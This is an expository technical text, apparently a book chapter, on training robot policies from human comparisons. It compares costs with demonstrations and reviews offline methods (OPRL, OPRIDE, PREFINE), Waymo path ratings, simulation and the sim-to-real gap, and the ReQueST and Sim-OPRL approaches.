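A program tracks the robot along a moving stretch of the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres from it, the program steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays the demonstration from there until the gripper is in firm contact. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten such interventions, the program stops guiding it so that the robot can find a better path than the person's.

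Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of practice per task, it succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each. Behaviour cloning with one to 20 demonstrations succeeded in 0% to 76% of attempts. HIL-SERL, which started from 20 demonstrations and had a person ready to intervene, took 237 minutes of training to match AutoSERL's success on all six tasks, compared with 154 for AutoSERL.

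The guide rail also makes practice safer, because the operator records a path that avoids obstacles. But the tasks were narrow. Every attempt in the main tests began with the same arrangement, and a further test varied the plug's starting position by up to three centimetres. Liu and colleagues note that one path can't teach the robot to recover from many kinds of failure. A person still labelled the successes by hand. The result is good evidence that a little demonstration can greatly shorten practice on short, repeatable movements, but a task like setting a table is very different from those tested.

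### When comparisons cost less

The earlier cost formula can show when comparisons would be cheaper than demonstrations for the same final performance. Let c(rollout) be what that formula gives for one rollout, without the cost of judging comparisons. A demonstration occupies one person and one robot, so it costs

c(demo) = (t′ + s)(m + w) + d′

where t′ is the time it takes to steer the robot through the task and d′ is the expected repair cost. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Suppose training takes either D demonstrations and no practice, or n rollouts and q comparisons. Test rollouts are needed either way and cancel out. Comparisons then cost less if

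n × c(rollout) + q a w < D × c(demo)

which gives the break-even condition

n < [D × c(demo) − q a w] / c(rollout)

With the invented prices from the earlier example, a 30-second attempt with a 30-second reset costs $0.70, including $0.20 for repairs. Suppose a demonstration takes a minute to steer and 30 seconds to reset, and causes $0.05 of wear because a person moves the arm more carefully. It then costs $0.80, and 200 demonstrations cost $160. If the same $160 were spent on training from comparisons, judging 700 of them would cost about $16. The remaining $144 would pay for about 206 rollouts, compared with the 7,000 needed in the earlier example.

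The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Demonstration | Rollout | Comparisons are cheaper up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per robot | $0.80 | $0.70 | 206 rollouts |
| One person for seven robots that reset themselves | $0.80 | $0.41 | 348 rollouts |
| As in the first row, plus a $10,000 accident every 10,000 rollouts | $0.80 | $1.70 | 84 rollouts |
| As in the first row, but only one demonstration in 25 is usable | $20.00 | $0.70 | 5,692 rollouts |

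Rollouts in a simulator cost almost nothing, so a very large number of them can be run, and comparisons are clearly better than demonstrations if the task is at all hard to demonstrate.

RL-100 and RECAP complicate the calculation because their demonstrations weren't enough on their own. If the robot also has to practise after the demonstrations, the limit for comparison training becomes 206 rollouts plus the number used in practice. RL-100 averaged about 975 rollouts per task, which would raise the limit to about 1,180. An efficient off-policy method that needed 700 rollouts would therefore cost more than demonstrations that work by themselves, but less than demonstrations followed by that much practice. How close demonstrations get to the required performance can matter more than what each one costs.

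We can't tell from these figures which method is cheaper on a real robot. RL-100, RECAP and AutoSERL all learned from success labels or formulas rather than comparisons. None of these experiments trained the same robot to the same performance on the same task, once from demonstrations and once from comparisons, and counted the operator time, robot time, resets, repairs and accidents for each. The formula shows what such a test would have to measure.

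### What comparisons add

Some tasks, like the simulated backflip, have no usable demonstrations. Demonstrations can also be unavailable for ordinary household tasks. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık observes that adapting a general robot policy to a new task usually takes hundreds of good demonstrations, often given by remote control, and that most people can't provide them.

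Comparisons can also train a policy to outperform its demonstrator. Imitation tends to reproduce an operator's delays and mistakes, but a robot can discard them through practice. RL-100's policy for pushing a block into a slot completed 20 successful attempts in the time its demonstrator needed for 17. In AutoSERL's plug task, the trained policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 for a deliberately imperfect demonstration.

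Both policies improved through rewards, so they are evidence that practice helps in general. Speed is easy to reward with a clock. Comparisons are more useful when people can recognise an improvement but not measure it, for instance when a robot arm hands someone a full cup in a way that feels steady and unhurried.

Another reason to ask for comparisons is that people can't always demonstrate what they prefer. An operator steering a robot arm shows what they can manage with the controls, which may not be what they would like the robot to do. Someone who can't walk couldn't demonstrate their preferred exoskeleton gait at all.

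A comparison conveys much less information than a demonstration. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, while a 30-second demonstration at ten commands a second contains 300 examples of what to do, each with a value for every joint. Bıyık warns that a robot may therefore need even more interactions with comparisons than with demonstrations, which would be impractical for people at home.

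Better questions reduce this disadvantage. Bıyık reports that choosing the comparisons expected to reveal the most about a person's preferences made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. People can also say how strongly they prefer one attempt, or describe what they would change. His group found that learning from corrections in everyday language, such as "cut larger slices", took little more than half as long as learning from comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one attempt per answer.

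Training can also combine demonstrations with comparisons. Bıyık's group has used demonstrations to form an initial estimate of what a person wants and comparisons to refine it. A few dozen demonstrations could teach the cup-placing arm to reach the shelf without breaking anything, and people could then compare its attempts to decide how fast it should move and which way the handle should face. The arm would still have to try different speeds and handle positions, but it would start from a policy that can already hold a cup.

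## Comparing recorded behaviour instead of new rollouts

Laboratories and companies often have many hours of recordings from robots' earlier tasks. People can compare clips from these recordings to train a reward model, and an offline algorithm can then use that model to train a policy on the same recordings. The robot doesn't have to move for either step. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), a workshop paper, proposed this combination. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) developed it further and called the method OPRL.

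Behaviour cloning also trains a policy without moving the robot, but it needs recordings of somebody doing the task well. OPRL can use failed attempts, recordings of other tasks, and even random movement.

### From old recordings to a new policy

The method starts by cutting a fixed dataset of rollouts into short clips. A person compares a few random pairs of clips (five in the simplest test), and seven reward models train on the answers. The models start from different random weights, so their predictions can differ on clips unlike those the person has compared.

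The program then looks for the pair on which the models disagree most. If a share p of them predict that the person will prefer clip A to clip B, the disagreement is

p(1 − p)

Suppose clip A shows the arm placing a cup quickly and clip B shows it placing the cup slowly. If four of the seven models rank A above B, the disagreement is 4/7 × 3/7, or about 0.24. If six do, it is about 0.12, and if all seven do, it is zero. The program therefore gives priority to questions about pairs that split the models four to three.

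The person compares that pair, and the program trains the models on all the answers so far and searches again. After the last question, the program uses the learned reward to score every step in the dataset, including steps nobody has watched.

The last stage is offline reinforcement learning. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, in which the policy learns to repeat the recorded actions but gives each one the weight

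exp[(R − V) / β]

R is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, and V is the average total from the same situation. β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. If β is 1, an action that led to one point more than average has a weight of 2.72, about seven times the weight of 0.37 for an action that led to one point less.

In most of the tests, a program answered the comparisons according to the true reward. For a small simulated maze, 15 answers produced a policy nearly as good as one trained on the true reward for a million recorded steps. Asking about the pairs with the most disagreement worked better than asking about random pairs on four of the five main tasks, with three runs each. But when Shin and colleagues used a different offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning, random pairs did better on both maze tasks, so the best way to choose questions may depend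 on the algorithm that trains the policy.

### An orbit that no recording contained

In another maze test, the recordings showed a simulated point travelling between random places on a grid. One of the researchers compared clips and preferred those where the point moved counterclockwise. The resulting policy kept circling the maze, although no recording showed a full loop.

Shin and colleagues say only that the orbit took "a small number" of queries. In a related test, the point had to reach a goal without crossing an area that the supervisor wanted it to avoid. This took 25 comparisons chosen by disagreement, after the initial training.

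The policy could learn to orbit because the recordings contained every part of an orbit. Some showed the point moving right along the bottom of the maze, others showed it moving up the right-hand side, and so on. The reward model learned which direction people preferred in each place, and offline reinforcement learning joined the parts into an orbit.

Under Zhan and colleagues' worst-case theory, having all the steps somewhere in the recordings may not be enough when people compare whole rollouts. The maze was an easier case because people compared short clips, and four numbers for the point's position and velocity were enough to tell whether it was moving the right way. Whether a cup's landing is good may also depend on how the arm gripped it several seconds earlier.

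In a pilot study, all six participants successfully taught the orbit. Each person also answered 100 comparisons for a separate task in which the point had to reach a goal. Training on 15 comparisons selected from the pooled answers gave a score of 122.6, and training on 15 random ones gave 122.5, so the selection made no real difference here. The score for the true reward was 134.6.

OPRL can also make a rare behaviour much more common. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 rollouts in which a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it moved at random. The pole was balanced for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings and for 111 steps under the trained policy.

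### When the reward hardly matters

Shin and colleagues also found a problem with the standard tests for offline learning. They replaced the true reward with zero at every step, or with the same average value at every step, and trained policies on the same recordings. These policies often did about as well as policies trained on the true reward:

| Simulated task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
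|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, recordings of medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Running robot, recordings of medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Larger maze, recordings of trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 |

On 12 of 17 tasks, the loss was less than 20% by the paper's measure. Advantage-weighted regression shows how this can happen. If every reward is zero, the return R and the value estimate V are zero too, so every action has a weight of exp(0) = 1. The method then becomes behaviour cloning, which works well if the recordings show skilled behaviour.

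A constant reward adds up to the same total in every rollout if all the rollouts are equally long. But if a rollout ends when the robot falls over, a robot that stays upright longer collects more reward, so the policy can learn to stay upright even though the reward contains no information about hopping or walking. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks in 2017 to avoid this kind of hint.

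Some apparent successes at learning from comparisons are much less convincing when a constant reward is tested on the same task. On one hopping task, OPRL reached 98% of the performance obtained with the true reward, measured from the level of a random policy, but a constant reward reached 108%.

A better measure is the share of the possible improvement that the comparisons deliver:

(learned reward − trivial reward) / (true reward − trivial reward)

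Each term is the performance of a policy trained on that reward, and the trivial reward is zero or a constant, whichever does better. In the larger maze, OPRL scored about 122, so the share is (122 − 35) / (135 − 35), or 87%, which is much better evidence that the answers helped.

The check has to use the same algorithm as the main test. On one running task, replacing the true reward reduced performance by less than 5% with advantage-weighted regression but by about 80% with conservative Q-learning. For a physical robot, this check would be worth running before paying anyone to compare clips. If the recordings are so good that the reward hardly matters, behaviour cloning may be enough.

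### OPRIDE and training from ten comparisons

OPRL can select comparisons that aren't needed to learn a good policy. For example, its reward models might differ on which of two ways of knocking over a cup is worse. A person's answer would make the reward model more accurate, but a good policy would avoid both.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose pairs by disagreement about value, which is the total reward a policy can expect from a situation onward. Their program trains several reward models and a value function for each. For two value functions V₁ and V₂, it looks for the clips A and B that maximise

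|[V₁(A) − V₂(A)] − [V₁(B) − V₂(B)]|

Suppose both functions give a gentle placement 4 points, but V₁ gives a hard placement 7 and V₂ gives it −1. The result is |(4 − 4) − (7 − (−1))| = 8, so this is a good pair to ask about. The value functions assume that the policy will act well from each situation onward, so uncertainty about actions it would avoid affects the choice of pair less.

OPRIDE also reduces the weight of future rewards where the value estimates vary most. It lowers the discount factor, which multiplies a future reward once for every step of delay. Over ten steps, a factor of 0.99 leaves 90% of a reward, while 0.7 leaves about 3%. An overrated reward in the distant future therefore has less effect on the policy. In Yang and colleagues' tests of this setting on four tasks, 0.7 worked best.

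With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated arm tasks and OPRL averaged 30.4, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On six mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL averaged 27.1. A program answered the comparisons, and each result is an average over five runs.

Yang and colleagues repeated the zero-reward check on seven arm tasks. OPRL's scores on the same tasks come from their main results:

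| Task | Zero reward | OPRL, 10 comparisons | OPRIDE, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a coffee cup | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push around a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRL did worse than a zero reward on six of the seven tasks. A reward model trained on a few poorly chosen answers can therefore be worse than no reward model, because it leads the policy away from useful behaviour in the recordings.

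OPRIDE did better than a zero reward on every task in the table, but the difference on the pushing task was tiny. In a separate test on that task, it scored 50.9 with ten comparisons, below the zero-reward result. Its score rose to 76.8 with 20 comparisons and 84.0 with 100. Ten comparisons may be enough for some tasks, but the pushing scores are a reason to collect more.

In a further test on five Atari games, fifteen human evaluators each made 50 comparisons per game, and OPRIDE scored higher than the four other methods on every game. These experiments used simulated robots and video games, so they don't show how well the method works with worn grippers or badly lit recordings.

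### PREFINE and recordings of unsafe behaviour

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that can already do a task and uses recordings to make it safer. It used 100 safe and 20 unsafe recordings for each task. A program labelled each recording by checking whether its total harm, which the benchmark had already measured, stayed below a limit, and nobody compared clips.

The program turns the recordings into preferences between actions. For each recorded situation, the current policy proposes an action. The program treats the recorded action as better if the recording is safe, and the proposed action as better if it is unsafe. OHP-RL used an operator's interventions in a similar way, but it required the arm to be moving.

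The policy learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, the penalty is

−log σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−x)] and

Δ = log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

Here π is the probability of an action under the new policy, and π₀ is its probability under the original one. At the start, the two policies are the same, so Δ is zero and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred action and halves that of the rejected one, Δ becomes log 4. With β = 1, the penalty falls to 0.22. Training also has the policy imitate the safe recordings so that it keeps its ability to do the task.

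The preferences are often wrong, because the policy's proposed action may be no safer than the one in an unsafe recording. Verma and colleagues estimate that the share of wrong preferences fell from about 54% to 38% during training on a walking task, but only from about 70% to 62% on a running task.

They nevertheless report 60% to 92% fewer safety violations. Average harm ended below the limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks, while behaviour cloning of the safe recordings did this on only six. For a simulated four-legged robot, harm fell from eight times the limit to 13% of it, and the task score stayed at 0.93. But on a task with a rolling ball, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.41. A simulated car driving in a circle still exceeded its harm limit by 23%.

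The method still needs a few unsafe recordings. The benchmark's recordings came from policies that other researchers had trained in simulation, where accidents do no damage. For a real kitchen arm, 20 unsafe recordings might mean 20 spills or collisions. A company may already have such recordings from past accidents, but causing new accidents to complete the dataset would create the danger the method is meant to avoid.

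### Rating paths that no car has driven

People can also judge behaviour that hasn't happened. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo that includes people's ratings of possible paths through real traffic scenes. Its 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, show rare situations such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control.

A rater first finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and a program usually narrows these down to fewer than 12. The rater picks three different paths, including at least one good one.

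Each path starts with ten points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more if several problems occur together. The resulting scores imply comparisons between paths. For example, three paths with scores of 10, 7 and 4 give three ordered pairs.

The raters see each path drawn into the recorded scene and can move forward and backward in time to check whether it would bring the car too close to another road user. They can judge a dangerous swerve without putting anyone at risk, because no car has to drive it.

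However, the other road users still move as they did in the recording. Suppose the original car slowed down and a cyclist moved into the gap ahead. If a rater considers a path on which the car doesn't slow down, the recorded cyclist still moves over and the path appears to cause a collision, although the cyclist might have seen the faster car and waited.

The mistake can also make a path look too safe. If a path passes half a metre from a cyclist, the recorded cyclist rides straight on and there is no collision, but a real cyclist might be startled and swerve. Raters can use their experience to allow for such reactions, but they have to guess what would happen.

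Xu and colleagues use the ratings to score new driving policies without putting them on the road. At higher speeds, a policy's path counts as matching a rated one if, after three seconds, it is no more than one metre away sideways and four metres ahead or behind. The limits are wider after five seconds. A matching path gets the rater's score. Outside the limits, the score is multiplied by

0.1^(d − 1)

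where d is the larger of the two distances, each divided by its limit. If the path is 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10, d is 1.2 and the score is about 6.3. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and can't fall below 4.

This minimum means that a path unlike any of the rated ones gets a 4, whether it finds a clever way around an obstacle or steers into a wall. A policy can also get a 4 by following a path that the raters gave a 2. The ratings provide information about three possible responses to each scene, but almost none about the others.

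Developers have also used this score as a reward in training. The formula scores each path the policy suggests, so no car needs to drive it. One system trained this way, Poutine, scored 7.99 out of 10, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.56. Poutine also improved more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did, and Xu and colleagues attribute much of that difference to its choice of reward. But the two systems had different training data, and Poutine trained on the same measure that decided its ranking, so its higher score doesn't show that it would drive more safely than AutoVLA.

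### Who made the recordings

In offline comparison training, the robot's rollouts are recorded before training starts. For each arm task, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 recorded rollouts, 950 of them from a policy that chose random actions 80% of the time. At the earlier example's invented price of $0.70 per rollout, collecting 1,000 on a real arm would cost $700. Answering ten comparisons at four seconds each would cost about 22 cents.

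Reusing recordings from an earlier project costs very little. If an engineer has to make new ones, reducing the number of comparisons will save almost nothing, but the engineer can at least choose a safer way to collect them, such as steering the arm or running a reliable older policy. However, safer recordings may be less varied.

Rare events are particularly expensive to record. Xu and colleagues used software and human reviewers to search 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare situations. They kept about 0.03% of the distance, or one mile for roughly every 3,000 driven.

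For the case where people compare only recorded clips, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the policy's error that includes a term for how well the recordings cover the relevant behaviour. More comparisons don't reduce this term, so they can't make up for behaviour missing from the recordings, as in Zhan and colleagues' analysis. A learned world model could generate clips of that behaviour, but its predictions might be wrong.

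### The first real test

A policy trained offline still has to move the robot for the first time. It may have learned to join recorded movements that don't fit together on the real machine, or the gripper may have worn since the recordings. Someone has to supervise these first rollouts, with the same speed limits and emergency stops as for any other untested policy.

Developers may also need rollouts to choose the training settings. Yang and colleagues tried six discount factors and compared the resulting policies in simulation. On hardware, the robot would have to run each policy. If the best policies' success rates were as close as the 90% and 95% in the earlier example, testing all six could take about 2,580 rollouts, or 430 each. Larger differences would need fewer rollouts, and offline estimates might rule out some settings. But a method that trains without the robot may still need it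 for a long time afterwards.

Torne and colleagues' method is a practical compromise that alternates offline training with new rollouts on a real arm. Starting from existing recordings avoids random flailing, and later rounds can add behaviour that those recordings lacked.

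## Comparing behaviour in simulation

Unlike recordings of what robots have already done, a simulator can produce new behaviour for people to compare, and it does so without repairs or manual resets. Their comparisons are more useful the more closely the real robot would behave like the simulated one.

### Equations or recordings

A physics simulator calculates movement from equations that engineers have written down. For a drone, these cover gravity, the thrust of the propellers, the drag of the air and the delay in the motors. A simple formula for the delay is

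rate of change of motor speed = (commanded speed − current speed) / k

If the motor delay k is 0.05 seconds, the motor makes 63% of any change in speed within 0.05 seconds. If an engineer enters 0.03 by mistake, the simulated drone responds faster than the real one. The engineer therefore needs measurements from the real drone, such as its mass and motor delay, and usually a recording of its movement to check the simulation against.

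A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the camera images that would follow from recent images and an action. It can learn how a towel folds without anyone writing the equations, but only if the recordings show towels folding. It may predict badly in situations the recordings lack. A physics simulator is usually more accurate in those situations, because physical laws such as gravity still apply.

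Engineers sometimes combine video models with conventional simulators. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, describes a driving system called OmniDreams, which generates what the car's sensors would see while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

### A drone that learned to loop

In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a drone to fly powerloops, vertical loops that turn it upside down at the top. People can easily see which of two loops looks better, but a formula for smoothness, timing and style is hard to write.

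Training took up to 30 million steps. If the drone took 100 commands a second, that would be 83 hours in the air, or 1,000 flights on batteries that last five minutes. An untrained policy would also crash on many of the early flights. The researchers therefore did all the training in a physics simulator and used data to correct its propeller model.

Their method, REC, changes the reward model. Instead of a single score for each step, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation, which reflects how uncertain the score is. For two rollouts with mean totals M(A) and M(B) and standard deviations S(A) and S(B),

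P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [M(A) − M(B)] / √[S(A)² + S(B)²] )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose A's mean is one point higher. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance that a person prefers A is 92%. If both are 2, it is only 64%. The model can therefore treat a close call as uncertain without having to give the two loops the same score.

REC trains five such models and adds random noise to the reward where they disagree, which encourages the policy to explore there. Before each round of training, it also resets the model that predicted the latest answers worst. In a separate test on a simulated walking robot, an earlier method called Preference PPO scored 719, while training on the true reward scored 931. The new formula raised Preference PPO's score to 778, and the noise raised it to 829. Adding resets gave a score of 815, so they didn't help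 in this test.

On the powerloop, REC reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a carefully hand-written reward, while Preference PPO reached 55.2%. Each figure is an average over three runs with 1,000 comparisons. But a program answered those comparisons by picking whichever rollout scored higher under the hand-written reward, so the percentages measure how well each method recovered that reward.

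The hand-written reward agreed with human preferences only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. A policy could therefore score 100% on that reward and still fly loops that people dislike.

In another run, a person made 1,000 comparisons, which would take less than three hours at ten seconds each. Merk and colleagues then put the policies trained with each method on a real drone without further training, and it flew the manoeuvres. This is good evidence that a policy trained from comparisons can do its exploring in a simulator, at least when engineers understand the machine's physics well. The simulator also didn't have to reproduce what a camera would see, because the policies received numbers for position, speed and orientation instead of images.

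A simulator can also start both clips from exactly the same state, which makes the comparison cleaner. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues did this for off-road navigation in a two-dimensional simulator (*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, and people ticked reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance". The researchers trained a reward model on 350 comparisons and added its score to an ordinary task reward. The success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, but they tested it in only four scenes.

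### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance or safety when a policy trained in simulation runs on hardware. If an arm places 95% of simulated cups correctly but only 80% of real ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. The cause may be an incorrect value in the simulator, such as one for motor delay, or something the simulator leaves out, such as worn rubber on the gripper.

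Suppose the arm holds a 300-gram cup between two fingers. Friction has to carry the cup's weight W, so each finger must press with a force F of at least

F = W / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction. The cup weighs 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, 2.9 newtons of pressure is enough, and the policy may learn to press with 3.5. If the real cup is wet and μ is 0.25, the arm needs 5.9 newtons and drops the cup.

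Engineers often deal with this by randomising the physics. They draw new values for μ, masses, delays and camera positions in every simulated rollout, so the policy has to work across the whole range. If the real values lie within that range, the policy has a good chance of working on the real robot.

However, a wide range can make the task harder in simulation than it is in reality. If μ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, a grip that never slips needs 7.4 newtons. If a paper cup collapses at 6 newtons, no single grip works for every value. The policy would have to notice slipping and adjust, or the engineer could measure some real cups. If these showed that μ is always at least 0.25, a grip of 5.9 newtons would be just enough.

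Randomised physics can distort a comparison if, for example, a cup is dry in one clip and wet in the other, just as worn fingers can on a real arm. Using the same physics values for both clips avoids this.

More seriously, people may prefer behaviour that works only in the simulator. Suppose the simulated paper cup is completely rigid. A tight grip then looks secure, so people prefer it and the reward model learns to score it highly. Their answers were sensible given what they saw, but the real arm crushes the cup. More comparisons in the same simulator won't correct this because nobody sees a cup collapse.

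### Why a loop is easier to simulate than a cup

A drone in open air touches nothing, so the forces on it change fairly smoothly. A small error in the simulator therefore usually leads to a small error in the flight path, which the policy can correct at the next command.

Small position errors matter much more when objects touch. If two hard surfaces press together like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of a tenth of a millimetre changes the force by 10 newtons. The same error can also make a plug catch on the edge of its socket instead of going in. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies inserting a charger into a socket as a task that is still hard to simulate.

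Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a towel can bend at every point and rub against itself. Its movement also depends on how stiff, damp and worn the cloth is. A simulator can approximate the towel with a mesh of connected points, but this takes more computation and more measurements than simulating a cup.

People are harder still to simulate because they react to the robot. When an arm first hands someone a cup, they may wait until the arm stops. After a week, they may reach while it is still moving, so the timing the policy learned no longer suits them. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from the people they work with. They describe simulation as a safe way to start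 and suggest that simulated people can help with training, but they still consider data from real people essential.

Virtual reality is a possible compromise, since a real person can react to a robot that can't hit them. Coroiu and colleagues used it to collect feedback on how a robot moved around people. Some participants gave feedback when the system asked for it, and others gave it whenever they wanted. The volunteered feedback matched people's sense of safety more closely than the requested feedback did. This may put comparison training at a disadvantage, because the program normally decides when to ask.

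### How ReQueST imagines danger

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that lets people judge dangerous behaviour that no machine has performed. A computer first trains a world model on recordings of the machine moving around. It then uses the world model to generate imagined rollouts, people judge them, and the computer trains a reward model on their answers. After several rounds of this, the machine uses the reward model to act in the real environment for the first time.

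The program generates four kinds of rollout for people to judge:

- rollouts on which several reward models disagree
- rollouts with very high predicted rewards, which may reveal behaviour that the reward model overrates
- rollouts with very low predicted rewards, which add examples of unsafe behaviour
- rollouts unlike any that people have judged before

Nothing forces an imagined rollout to be physically possible, so the program looks for the one that maximises

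J + λ log p

J measures how useful the rollout is for one of the four purposes, p is how likely the world model considers it, and λ sets the importance of realism. With some invented values for the cup-placing arm, the totals are:

| Imagined rollout | J | log p | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle placement | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Hard placement | 3 | −2 | 2.8 | 2 | −7 |
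| Cup passes through the shelf | 5 | −20 | 3 | −5 | −95 |

With λ at 0.1, the program shows people an impossible event. With λ at 5, it shows them another gentle placement, which teaches the reward model little. With λ at 0.5, it shows them the hard placement, which would settle whether people mind a slammed cup without the arm having to slam one.

In these tests, simulated users labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could be used instead. On a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the trained agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But the world model learned from recordings of random movement, which would itself be dangerous on a real machine.

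### Apples near a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random movement with careful human exploration. They tested this in a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent had to collect three apples. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In the main test, the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

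Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent around the arena, with instructions to explore thoroughly but avoid the edge. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 rollouts of up to 15 seconds each, which were used to train the world model.

One contractor then watched imagined clips and drew a curve for each, between −1 and 1, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. This method, called reward sketching, takes longer than comparing two clips but gives a value for every step. The first 500 sketches, of clips with random actions, took eight hours, and the next 200, of clips with very high or very low predicted rewards, took two. Rahtz and colleagues also wrote a rule that gave the agent a bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have rewarded it for standing beside one.

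The agent planned with the world model instead of learning a separate policy. At each decision, it simulated 128 random sequences of 100 actions, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 actions and planned again.

The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across arenas of different sizes, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the rollouts containing these mistakes from the training data, the final agent was about as safe as before.

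Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, while the world model kept improving with more exploration. The ten hours of feedback were therefore more than enough, and exploration required the most resources.

Most of the cost therefore moved from the learner to people. At the invented rates used earlier, 160 hours of steering a real robot would cost $4,800, before resets and repairs, and ten hours of feedback would cost $200. ReQueST also needs more exploration data than behaviour cloning needs demonstrations, because people have to cover the whole environment rather than just a good route through it.

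Rahtz and colleagues doubt that people can explore safely in every task. Twenty contractors can steer an agent around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely. Exploration also has to show people approaching danger and turning back, which is impossible if there are no intermediate states between safety and disaster. In their example, a porcelain cup held by a robot high above a stone floor is safe until the gripper opens, and then nothing can save it. They suggest dropping plastic cups instead and hoping that the world model generalises to porcelain. They leave tests on a real robot to future work.

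### Comparing imagined rollouts

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents Sim-OPRL, a method that uses comparisons instead of the sketches used in the 3D ReQueST test. Like OPRL, Sim-OPRL starts from a fixed dataset, but it trains several world models on that data, and people compare rollouts simulated by these models instead of recorded clips.

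To choose which two rollouts a person should compare, the program trains a policy for each of several reward models, runs these policies in the world model, and picks the pair for which the predicted preference is least certain. Each policy is a plausible attempt at the task under one reward model, so people spend less time than with OPRL comparing behaviour that a good policy would avoid.

The program is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about physics. It will ask about a hard placement that people might turn out to like, but it avoids movements for which the world models disagree about what would happen. The final policy is cautious about both, and maximises

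R − λ₁U₁ − λ₂U₂

R is the predicted reward, U₁ and U₂ measure disagreement among the reward models and among the world models, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the penalty weights. Suppose putting a cup down hard has an R of 7, a U₁ of 1, and a U₂ of 5 because the world models disagree about whether the cup bounces. Putting it down gently has an R of 4, a U₁ of 0.5, and a U₂ of 0.2. If both weights are 1, subtracting the penalties leaves 1 for the hard placement and 3.3 for the gentle one, so the policy places the cup gently.

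Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible score, on a scale of 100. They also included a method that asks about new rollouts in the actual environment:

| Task | OPRL, chosen by uncertainty | Sim-OPRL | New rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
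| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The learner still generally learned more from new rollouts, because they also showed how the environment really behaves. But on a robot they may not be worth the price. If a robot task had the numbers in the last row, 75 comparisons of new rollouts could require 150 attempts, which would cost $105 at the earlier figure of $0.70 per attempt. Sim-OPRL's 150 extra comparisons would take ten minutes at four seconds each and cost about $3.

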